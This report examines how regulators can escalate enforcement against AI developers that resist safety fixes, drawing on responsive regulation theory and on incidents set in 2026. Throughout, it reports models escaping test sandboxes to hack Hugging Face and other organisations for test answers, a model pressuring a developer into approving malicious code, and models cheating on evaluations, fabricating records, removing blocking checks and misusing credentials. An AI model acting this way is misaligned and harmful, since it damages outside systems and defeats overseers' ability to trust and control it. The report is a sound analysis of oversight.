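# Escalating enforcement against AI developers that resist safety fixes

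## Who can require an AI developer to fix a safety problem

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which power chatbots, write software and increasingly act on their own as agents. When a test or an accident shows that a developer's model or practices are unsafe, the developer usually fixes the problem itself. If it doesn't, the outcome depends largely on who asks for the fix, because most of the bodies that examine AI models have no legal power over the companies that build them.

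California's SB 53, a state law from September 2025, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These definitions are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute.

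A fix, or safety remediation, is a change to a model, a safeguard or a practice that removes or reduces a demonstrated risk. Fixes differ in how much authority within a company they require. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's account of an accident in its own testing, describes several kinds. One is a safeguard on the model. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its stronger models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or in tests. Another is a change to the test environment, with more isolated virtual machines and tighter limits on internet access. A third is a company-wide practice. OpenAI is writing clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, and it expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A small team can probably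 build a better test environment, but a rule about who may halt research needs somebody with authority over several teams.

Resistance means refusing, delaying or evading a fix after the developer has had both the evidence and a reasonable deadline. Bad behavior before then does not count as resistance. Escalation means moving to a more senior person or to a more coercive legal step. Moving to a more senior person does not always add legal force, since a letter to a chief executive has none.

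### The incidents of summer 2026

Much of the enforcement in the second half of 2026 traces back to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its staff caught the intruder, an autonomous AI agent system, in mid-July. The first public account is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The system had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and its log contained more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it reported the break-in to law enforcement. It did not know whose model the system used.

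On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. The models got out of the test environment, onto the internet and into Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for the answers to the test. OpenAI called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". A week later it added that the models had also used four accounts on four other services, and a few more in separate tests, but that it had found nothing else as serious. By late August it was calling the episode a "warning shot" for itself and for the world.

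Both companies have a claim to the discovery. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team had found the activity internally, but according to the dates it published in August, the decisive alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public, and OpenAI made the link to Hugging Face on 20 July. In late May, a team inside OpenAI had already seen an agent with internet access it should not have had, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand what this meant. OpenAI has since conceded that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The most useful fact for a regulator may be that people in the company had seen the problem, but the warning did not reach those who could act on it.

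Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, then began reviewing its own records on 23 July. It stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found three incidents by the next. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of an outside organisation in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Three organisations were affected. In the worst case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. The rate is low, but the earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach at first had not detected anything either.

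OpenAI accepted that its models had behaved in misaligned ways (that is, against the goals of their assigned tasks) and that its safeguards had not covered the tests. Anthropic instead judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mostly in how people had set up the tests. Anthropic had told Claude in its prompts that there was no internet access, but there was. This explanation suits Anthropic and is only partly convincing. In one of the three incidents, the model recognized in its reasoning that the target was a real company's system and carried on attacking. The newest of the three models did stop. The distinction matters because a set-up failure calls for a better test environment, while a model failure calls for more training.

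At this stage neither company was refusing anything. OpenAI brought in two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour, and Anthropic was in talks with METR about a similar review. Both had briefed the European Commission before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Even so, California sued OpenAI in November, and Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission had since sent both companies requests for information and was planning formal probes.

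### Bodies that can compel and bodies that work by agreement

A regulator here means a public body that can legally compel a developer to act. "Oversight body" is a broader term that covers anyone who examines a developer's safety, including those who can do so only with the developer's consent.

| Body | Ask for a fix | Compel information | Order a change | Fine | Stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
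| EU AI Office, within the European Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, on the EU market |
| US state attorneys general | Yes | Yes, by subpoena | Through a court | Through a court; in California up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 | Through a court |
| US federal bodies, under the executive order of June 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
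| Government testing institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Private evaluators, such as METR | Yes | Only what the developer agrees to share | No | No | No |
| The developer's own board | Yes | Yes, from its own staff | Yes | No | Yes |

The AI Office has the widest powers of any outside body in the table. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI providers, the Act's term for companies that put such models on the EU market. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), three days after Anthropic's disclosure. The European Commission's *Article 91* gives the official wording of the power to demand documents. A request must include its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and officials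 may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before sending it.

Article 93 gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, or that it restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also request measures to reduce a risk, but only where its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU. A company can avoid such a measure by offering commitments, which the Commission can then make binding. The Commission can back its requests with fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for developers with turnover above €500 million.

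That row may overstate what the Commission can do, for two reasons. First, the AI Office has limited staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the office had 145 people, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Second, the power to stop a model covers models on the market. The research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in was never on the market, and the Act has exemptions for research, though the people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment.

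State attorneys general can demand answers from a developer, but they must go to court for nearly everything else. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill lists failure to comply with that framework among the grounds for a penalty, and the state's attorney general enforces the law. The law therefore holds a company mainly to its own commitments, so a company that commits to little has fewer ways to violate it. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small, at 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer.

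Attorneys general can also use older, broader laws. California is suing OpenAI under public nuisance law and asking a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Attorneys general can also start with a request, as a coalition of states did in August when it asked OpenAI for transparency. Pennsylvania's Attorney General announced the request in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

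SB 53 also has a reporting duty, but it does not clearly cover the summer's events. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition covers deaths, injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Nobody has reported an injury from the Hugging Face break-in, so it would have to fit that last category, which is arguable either way. In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked for recommendations on extending the reports to loss-of-control events, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying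 Independent AI Auditors*.

The US federal government has chosen to rely on developers' agreement. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 sets up a voluntary scheme in which developers submit models for classified tests of the models' hacking ability. If officials designate a model as "covered", the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that earlier drafts had 90 days. The order may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance, a point that National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* treats as critical. In practice, the scheme may not be entirely voluntary. The administration had not published its framework by October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called it a "de facto" licensing system.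 A developer that wants to stay on good terms with Washington may find a voluntary request hard to refuse, but that pressure is political and can disappear if the politics change.

Two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, introduced a stronger measure on 23 July. Their AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, however, the bill's reporting duty covers only events outside structured testing. It would therefore not cover the break-in that the sponsors cite as an example, which happened during a structured test.

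Government testing institutes often know more about the models than regulators do. The UK AI Security Institute evaluates models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta before and after release, according to the OECD, but it relies on the companies to voluntarily give it access. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises a July report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, which argued for a dedicated UK regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when harms appear. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system the following month but declined to rule out legislation.

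The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, is even weaker. It cannot issue orders, so a large part of its leverage comes from publishing its assessments. In June, White House officials told it to stop publishing them, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

Private evaluators also need the developer's agreement. METR and Redwood Research could examine OpenAI's models because OpenAI agreed, and they published their own report in August. California's new audit laws, which Newsom signed on 9 September, set standards for who may audit AI systems and what an audit report must contain, including remedies for any deficiencies, but they do not require developers to commission an audit. Developers have a mild incentive to do so, since a court may take an audit into account if somebody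 later sues over harm from a model.

The developer's own board cannot fine anyone, but it can quickly do almost everything else in the table. It can question staff, order a change and halt a model that has never been released outside the company. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the July incident and received regular briefings on the new controls, which slowed the company's research. OpenAI itself deactivated the research model and blocked its own researchers from accessing it. None of the public bodies in the table could have ordered that in July without first going to a judge.

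## Why regulators start with persuasion and when they should stop

Regulators that can close a business usually begin by asking it to change. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) makes the best-known argument for this approach, drawing partly on Braithwaite's fieldwork with nursing homes, coal mines and drug companies. It proposes an enforcement pyramid, in which the regulator starts with persuasion and moves to harsher sanctions only when the firm fails to respond.

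In Ayres and Braithwaite's example, the regulator first tries to persuade the firm to comply. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes, then shuts the plant or suspends the firm's licence for a time, and finally takes the licence away for good. The steps form a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom and very few at the top. Ayres and Braithwaite don't insist on these steps, which they thought might suit workplace safety or nursing homes but not banking.

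### Why persuasion comes first

Persuasion takes less staff time than prosecution. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that mine inspectors who prosecute as a first resort will spend more time in court than in mines. This matters for the EU AI Office, which has 34 people working on regulation and compliance.

Inspectors also learn more when they are friendly. Braithwaite often saw a mine's safety director or a nursing home's head nurse take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a fix, and point to the files that proved it. The inspector could then use that evidence to be tough with head office. This is probably the best reason to start gently with AI developers, because their staff usually find out about a problem long before any regulator, as happened at OpenAI in May.

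Detailed rules also go out of date quickly where technology changes fast, so regulators have to persuade firms to follow the spirit of the law. If they punish every breach of the letter instead, firms look for loopholes and regulators write more rules to close them.

Ayres and Braithwaite also emphasize goodwill. Even where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, profit-making nursing homes often agreed to expensive changes, either because the law required them or because managers accepted that residents would be better off. Managers like these resent threats. In the book's example, an auditor treats a taxpayer who made an honest mistake as a cheat, and the taxpayer stops trying to understand the law and starts trying to win. The argument seems likely to hold for AI researchers who care about safety, but it is less clear whether it holds for the executives who set release dates.

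### Why persuasion needs a credible threat

Some firms will take advantage of a regulator that relies only on persuasion. Chester Bowles, drawing on his experience with US price controls in the Second World War, estimated that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. He thought the other 75% would probably comply too, but only if the threat to punish the 5% was convincing. These figures are one official's impression rather than measurements, but they explain why punishing one firm can affect whether others comply.

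The threat works only if firms believe the regulator would carry it out, so a law that allows only very harsh penalties can produce weak regulation. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a regulator whose only serious power is to take a television station off the air. The station knows that no government would allow this over a minor offence, so the regulator has almost no influence over minor offences. The AI Office would have the same problem if it could only remove models from the market, since few people would believe that it would withdraw a popular chatbot over a late document. Fines and binding commitments give it options between persuasion and withdrawal.

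The opposite problem arises when the harshest sanction is too small. A bold enough firm will then find violations that are worth more to it than any penalty. California's maximum of $1 million per violation of SB 53 could easily be too small to deter a large developer, which may be one reason the state sued OpenAI under an older and broader law.

There is some evidence that powerful regulators do not need to be harsh. Ayres and Braithwaite describe a survey of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, some of which had enormous powers but never or hardly ever used them. The Reserve Bank, for instance, could take over banks, and oil and gas regulators could stop production on a rig. Ayres and Braithwaite called these agencies "benign big guns". But they conceded that the survey could not measure how well each agency achieved its goals, so it only weakly supports the claim that big sanctions make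 persuasion work.

A regulator can also bluff. British water pollution inspectors could threaten only tiny fines, so they talked up the humiliation of a court appearance and acted as if prosecution was inevitable. Ayres and Braithwaite doubted that a US agency could keep this up for long, because American firms are quicker to go to court. A bluff would presumably not last long against a frontier AI developer either, because its lawyers would soon look up the maximum fine.

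### Why the regulator forgives

Once the firm complies, the regulator should go back to treating it as cooperative. If penalties continue whatever the firm does, it gains nothing by complying. Ayres and Braithwaite add that managers who are treated as responsible again are more likely to keep complying when nobody is checking.

A regulator that forgives a developer can lift the extra scrutiny and still remember, the next time a problem comes up, that the developer missed two deadlines before it acted. Forgiveness is also compatible with a hard penalty. A regulator can offer a firm a short, painful penalty if it helps carry it out, and a longer one if it fights. The US Securities and Exchange Commission did something like this when it persuaded firms such as Gulf Oil to pay for independent lawyers, who then published reports on the firms' misconduct.

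### The repeated game

Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, gives much the same advice without relying on goodwill. In Scholz's model, the firm cares only about its costs and the regulator only about results. The numbers below, for a pollution case, are partly hypothetical and partly drawn from two real cases in California, one where the firm and the regulator cooperated and one where they fought in court.

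| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | Firm pays $2 million; pollution falls by 100 tons | Firm pays $4 million; pollution falls by 125 tons |
| Firm evades | Firm pays $1 million; pollution falls by 50 tons | Firm pays $3 million; pollution falls by 75 tons |

If the two sides meet only once, they face a prisoner's dilemma and cooperation fails. The firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the regulator does, and the regulator gets another 25 tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. So the firm pays $3 million for a reduction of 75 tons, although both sides would prefer $2 million and 100 tons.

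Repetition changes the result. Suppose that the regulator plays "tit for tat": it is flexible in the first period, and after that it is strict if the firm evaded in the previous period and flexible if it complied. Let w be the firm's discount factor, meaning how much a cost in the next period counts today. If w is 0.8, a dollar next year counts as 80 cents now. (Scholz's w also includes the chance that there will be a next period at all.)

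A firm that always complies pays 2 + 2w + 2w² + ..., or 2/(1 − w) million dollars in total. A firm that always evades pays $1 million in the first period and $3 million in every later one, for a total of 1 + 3w/(1 − w) million dollars. Complying is cheaper if w is above 0.5. The threshold is the same for a firm that alternates between evading and complying, and a result by the political scientist Robert Axelrod implies that if neither constant evasion nor alternation beats steady compliance, no other strategy does. Scholz put w at about 0.8 for an average industrial company, based on a 20% cost of capital. On these numbers, most firms should comply out of self-interest alone.

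Sanctions can lower the threshold, but only if they fall more heavily on firms that evade. In another of Scholz's examples, such sanctions lowered it from 0.67 to 0.24. Raising every firm's penalty by the same amount would have changed nothing. The model also gives a reason to forgive firms that cheat. Putting them all on a permanent blacklist would discourage minor cheating, but a firm already on the list would have no reason to improve.

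Cooperation is harder to sustain when the regulator is slow to learn whether a firm complied. If this takes two years instead of one, an annual discount factor of 0.8 becomes 0.64, because the punishment comes later. It is also harder when the regulator keeps demanding more from firms that already cooperate. Those firms may start resisting together, returning both sides to strict enforcement and evasion.

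### What refusal costs a developer

The same arithmetic works for an AI developer, here with invented numbers. Suppose that a safety fix costs the developer 10 per period for as long as it is in place, perhaps because extra monitoring slows down research. The developer can refuse for one period and save 10. The regulator then makes it comply, so from the next period on it pays for the fix just as it would have done anyway. But it also faces close scrutiny, which costs another 6 per period for T periods. In today's terms the scrutiny costs

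6 × (w + w² + … + w^T)

and refusal pays if this is less than 10.

With w at 0.9, a developer that refuses loses 5.4 from one period of scrutiny, which is too little to deter it. A second period raises the loss to 5.4 + 4.86 = 10.26, which is enough. A regulator can therefore forgive a patient developer fairly soon and still deter refusal.

When w is 0.5, the first period of scrutiny reduces the developer's payoff by 3, the second by 1.5, the third by 0.75 and so on. The total reduction never exceeds 6, so even permanent scrutiny would not outweigh the gain from refusing. The same is true for any w below 0.625.

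A developer that is racing to release a model may well be below the cut-off. If its executives think that the next few months will determine who gets the customers, they will give little weight to years of extra audits. Scholz made a similar point about firms close to bankruptcy, which care little about future rewards.

Threatening such a developer with longer scrutiny won't work, but the regulator can make each period of scrutiny harsher. With w still at 0.5, two periods with a loss of 14 each count as 10.5 to the developer, which is enough to deter it. The regulator can also act sooner. If it responds in half the time, the developer saves only 5 before scrutiny begins. Four half-periods of scrutiny, with a loss of 3 each, then count as about 5.4, so the developer no longer gains by refusing, even though it is as impatient as before and loses the same amount per month of scrutiny. A sanction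 that delays the release itself would probably work best, because the developer is in a hurry to release.

### Three kinds of violator

Many real firms are not as calculating as the firm in these games. In another 1984 essay, Robert Kagan and Scholz distinguished three kinds of violator, each requiring a different response.

A calculating firm breaks a rule when it expects to gain by it. The regulator should act like a police officer toward such a firm, checking often and making sure the penalty is larger than the gain. This group would include a developer that understands the evidence but wants to release before a competitor does.

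The principled objector thinks the rule, or the way an official has applied it, is unreasonable. Kagan and Scholz wanted the regulator to behave more like a politician with such a firm by listening to the objection, explaining the rule and changing the demand if the firm turns out to be right. An AI developer might argue, for example, that a safeguard would block far more legitimate security research than attacks. Fining the developer before answering its argument would only confirm its low opinion of the regulator.

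The incompetent firm means to comply but fails because its managers don't know the rule or don't know what their own staff are doing. Such a firm needs a consultant more than a police officer. Much of what went wrong in the summer of 2026 looks like this, including Anthropic's mistaken prompts and the early warning that OpenAI's leaders misunderstood. A fine might have made both companies more careful, but it would not have helped them find what to repair.

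A regulator seldom knows at the start which kind of developer it is dealing with, and a calculating developer has good reason to pose as one of the other two. A firm's behavior can also change from month to month. Ayres and Braithwaite found that managers had both a profit-seeking and a law-abiding side, and that skilled inspectors worked to bring out the law-abiding one. Their pyramid partly avoids the need to identify the kind of firm, because the regulator tries the remedies in order. It first appeals to responsibility and offers advice, then penalizes refusal, and if the firm still does not respond, takes away the firm's ability to do harm.

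A regulator should stop relying on persuasion once it has given the developer the evidence and a reasonable deadline, and the developer still hasn't made the fix. A developer that resists because it calculates that doing so is profitable should face a penalty larger than its gain. One that disagrees with the fix should get a formal decision it can appeal, but if the risk is serious, it should have to apply the fix in the meantime. One that lacks the competence to make the fix may need a detailed order and outside help, and should be fined only if it ignores them.

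Missing the deadline has to have consequences, because a firm can use negotiation to gain time. Langbein and Kerwin showed in 1985 that a rational firm will often hold out even when it expects to comply in the end, since holding out at least postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted this criticism of simple tit for tat and proposed moving the firm up a level of enforcement each time it delays, with more inspections as well as higher penalties.

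### Whether escalation works in practice

Responsive regulation had long been influential, but Nielsen and Parker (2009) noted in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* that researchers had rarely tested the theory as a whole. They separated two versions of it so that it could be measured. In the tit-for-tat version, the regulator matches its response to the firm's behaviour. The "restorative justice" version gives more weight to discussion and repairing the harm.

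In a companion study, Parker and Nielsen looked at how Australian businesses saw their regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission. Businesses that saw it as a threat managed their compliance somewhat better. Those that saw it as both strong and fair had better compliance management and better attitudes towards compliance. This supports Ayres and Braithwaite, but only a minority of businesses saw the regulator as both strong and fair. The causation could also partly run the other way, since a firm that already takes the law seriously may find it easier to think well of the regulator.

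The best evidence on escalating enforcement comes from air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency labels serious and repeat offenders "high priority violators", then inspects them more often and fines them more until they fix their problems. Regulators gave one Texas oil refinery this label after a closed valve caused a leak in 2011. When the refinery had another minor release in 2012, they doubled the fine. They returned it to normal treatment in 2013, after it had paid for two improvements, including better emissions monitoring.

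Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effects of this escalation. They built a model of when a plant will invest in pollution control, fitted it to enforcement records, and simulated how plants would respond if every violator faced the same fines. With total fines unchanged, pollution damage would be 164% higher. To keep damage at its actual level without escalation, the agency would have to raise fines by 519%.

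Blundell and colleagues' 2018 working paper, an earlier version of the study, uses more than 2.3 million quarterly observations of individual plants, covering nearly all industrial facilities in high-polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. Being a high priority violator costs the average plant as much as a fine of $10,900 per quarter, on top of the actual fines and inspections. A new investment in pollution control costs as much as a fine of about $480,000. The label alone would take 11 years to cost a plant that much, so the higher fines and extra inspections that come with it must matter too.

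The working paper also reports that removing escalation altogether led to nearly 23 times as many high priority violators, but making fines rise even more steeply had only a small effect on pollution. This matters for designing a pyramid for AI because most of the benefit seems to come from treating persistent violators differently from other violators.

These results strongly support escalation against firms that weigh costs. They provide much less evidence about persuasion, because the plants in the model respond only to costs and the alternative policies have only been simulated. Regulating these plants is also easier than regulating AI. The agency inspects tens of thousands of plants against standards it has used for decades, whereas there are only a handful of frontier AI developers and their products change every few months.

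No comparable data exist for AI yet. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) instead simulates a market with six AI developers, a regulator, an evaluator, the media, several kinds of funder and 51 groups of consumers. Each run lasts 40 rounds, each representing roughly a month. In some runs language models make the organisations' strategic decisions, and in others fixed rules do. The regulator escalates through a series of interventions and has to wait between them. It sees published test scores, incident reports and news coverage, but not how capable or safe the developers' models are.

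In the experiment, though, Dave and colleagues varied whether developers could see the contents of a benchmark, a standard test for AI models. Keeping the contents private brought scores closer to users' actual satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened the gap on a few. Because they didn't vary the regulator's policy, this comparison can't show whether escalation makes developers safer.

A simulation like this could still be useful for enforcement, for example to test whether simulated developers spend more on safety when the regulator waits less time. But the result would depend on assumptions Dave and colleagues built in, such as that spending on safety reduces incidents. They describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses, not predictions, which seems right. Their simulated regulator is also weaker than the AI Office, which can demand internal documents.

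### Objections to the pyramid

Baldwin and Black (2008) object in *Really responsive regulation* that the pyramid works poorly for firms with several regulators. Tit for tat depends on a clear signal, which a firm doesn't get if one agency forgives it and another sues it. OpenAI is in roughly this position, with the European Commission demanding information from it and California suing it. Its lawyers may reasonably conclude that anything it volunteers to one authority could reach another, which would undo the main advantage of starting with friendly talks.

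Regulators can reduce this problem by agreeing on who leads, what the fix is and when it is due. Firms can also tell agencies apart to some extent. One nursing home administrator told Braithwaite that inspectors from one agency were nice to work with and those from another always assumed the worst. Having several regulators can even help. Braithwaite's *responsive regulation* describes a later version, the pyramid of networked escalation, in which a regulator with few powers of its own escalates by bringing in other organisations. For example, a testing institute that cannot issue orders could take an unfixed problem to a body that can.

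A more serious objection is that escalating one step at a time is too slow when the harm could be catastrophic. A warning letter is no use if the model escapes, or helps somebody build a weapon, before the developer replies. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails with a profit-seeking firm that the regulator will meet only once, because there is no later round to punish it in. Some decisions in AI also give the regulator only one chance, even when the developer is around for years. For example, once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall the copies.

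Part of the reply is that the steps have no fixed length. A regulator can allow a year for a paperwork problem and a day for a dangerous one. It can also issue an emergency order that halts the model at once, while talks about blame and long-term fixes start at the bottom of the pyramid as usual. This answers the objection only if the regulator has the power to issue such an order and learns of the danger in time. Otherwise, step-by-step escalation is the wrong tool for catastrophic risks, even if it works well for air pollution.

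The last objection is that sanctions provoke defiance, and Ayres and Braithwaite agree that they can. Firms that feel bullied share legal tactics and build a culture of resistance. They blame the US workplace safety agency for causing this with constant small fines that annoyed firms without frightening them. Larger threats do not always solve the problem. *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* cites research on political uprisings, where nonviolent resistance was twice as likely to succeed as armed struggle, and concludes that the "big gun" idea fails as a general theory. Uprisings are very different from company law, but the example shows that the harshest option can weaken the side that holds it.

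Regulators also tend to misjudge how they come across. Using observation, interviews and a survey, Mascini and Van Wijk (2009) found in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority* that inspectors used different styles in comparable cases, and that firms tended to see them as more coercive than the inspectors intended. An official may therefore think talks are still friendly when the company already feels under attack.

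The Australian results suggest that it helps when regulators are visibly fair, and fairness depends mostly on procedure. A regulator can give its reasons, warn the firm before each step and say in advance what would end the penalty. Given the Dutch findings, the AI Office might also do well to tell a developer when a conversation is informal and what would make it formal.

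## How to tell resistance from disagreement about the evidence

A developer that won't make a fix may simply think the regulator is wrong about the problem, and sometimes it will be right. Even experts disagree about what a test of an AI model shows. In July 2026, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. But according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised the test. Better training may have left little to fix, but if the models only recognised the test, the problem may still be there.

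### What the regulator has to show first

Before escalating, a regulator should be able to show that the defect is reproducible, that it could cause harm, that a feasible fix exists, that the developer had notice of it, and that a reasonable deadline has passed. Suppose a tester finds that a company's coding agent sometimes uses other people's passwords to finish a task. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports similar behavior at OpenAI, whose own audits have caught its models using credentials that weren't theirs.

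A defect can be reproducible without appearing in every run. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created AISI's July test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 attacked frequently there too. Rare defects are harder to reproduce. Anthropic's break-ins occurred in about one in 23,500 runs. At that rate, a tester would have about a 4% chance of seeing one in 1,000 runs and would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance. So a developer that sees nothing in a few hundred runs has not refuted a finding this rare.

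The regulator also has to explain how the defect would hurt somebody. If the tester switched off a safeguard that would stop the coding agent in the released product, the defect is real but probably wouldn't hurt anyone.

A feasible fix is one the company could make with known methods. In December 2025 the UK government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that AISI could get around the safeguards of every system it had tested. An order to make a model impossible to misuse would therefore require something no company had achieved. But between two generations of models, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours. A regulator could reasonably ask a company with weaker safeguards to match what others have achieved.

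Notice means a written finding that includes the prompts, model version and settings, so the developer can repeat the test. The developer should also get a chance to reply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors give companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions.

The deadline should depend on the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) tells organisations to deal with software vulnerabilities within hours, not days. Blocking the coding agent's access to stored passwords might take about that long, but retraining the model would take much longer. The regulator can set a short deadline for a temporary block and a longer one for the permanent repair.

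### Four responses that look alike

At first, the regulator sees only that the defect is still there. The developer may be disputing the finding, unable to fix the defect, delaying the fix or refusing to make it, and each of these leaves different signs.

| Response | Signs | Question to ask the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Disputing the finding | It names a specific error, shares its own data and reruns the test | What result would change your mind? |
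| Lacking the ability | It accepts the finding, shows failed attempts and asks for help | What have you tried, and what can you restrict in the meantime? |
| Delaying | It accepts the finding in general terms, misses dates and keeps raising new objections | Who is in charge of the fix, and what will they finish this week? |
| Refusing | It says no, stops answering or releases the model unchanged | If the finding holds up, will you make the fix? |

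Only delay and refusal count as resistance, but a developer can easily present delay as a dispute about the evidence. A developer with an honest objection can usually say what result would change its mind, and it should want a new test soon because it expects the result to support its objection. A developer that is stalling tends to raise a new objection whenever the regulator answers the last one. The regulator can offer a joint test and agree with the developer beforehand on what would count as a failure. If the developer declines without a good reason, or fails the test and keeps arguing, the regulator should treat the dispute as delay.

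A company's claim that it can't fix a model needs a similar check, because the company can usually still restrict the model. If the coding agent keeps using other people's passwords after retraining, the company can block its access to the systems that store them, or withdraw the feature. A company that says it can't fix a serious defect and also rejects every temporary limit is in effect refusing.

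A developer can be unhelpful without resisting. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute. This deprived AISI of evidence before the release, but submitting models is voluntary, and there was no finding yet for Anthropic to resist.

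### What each kind of evidence is worth

Developers have the best access to their own models, so their tests can find things that outsiders miss. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits in which AI agents with a lot of computing power search for failures. Besides the misused credentials, the audits found models that removed checks blocking their progress and models that fabricated records without telling the user, as Infobae reported. A regulator can generally believe unfavorable results like these, because a company has little reason to invent evidence against itself. Favorable results deserve more suspicion because the developer chose the tests and, as Brundage and colleagues point out, public information rarely lets outsiders judge whether a company softened or withheld negative findings.

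Independent replication removes that conflict of interest, but independent testers make mistakes too. AISI ran five leading models through 475 test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, so a developer may fairly ask whether its model did the dangerous task. AISI calls its figures lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. AISI also set up one test wrongly, so that no model could solve it. That test was useless as a measure of skill, but it still exposed alarming behaviour when one model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems.

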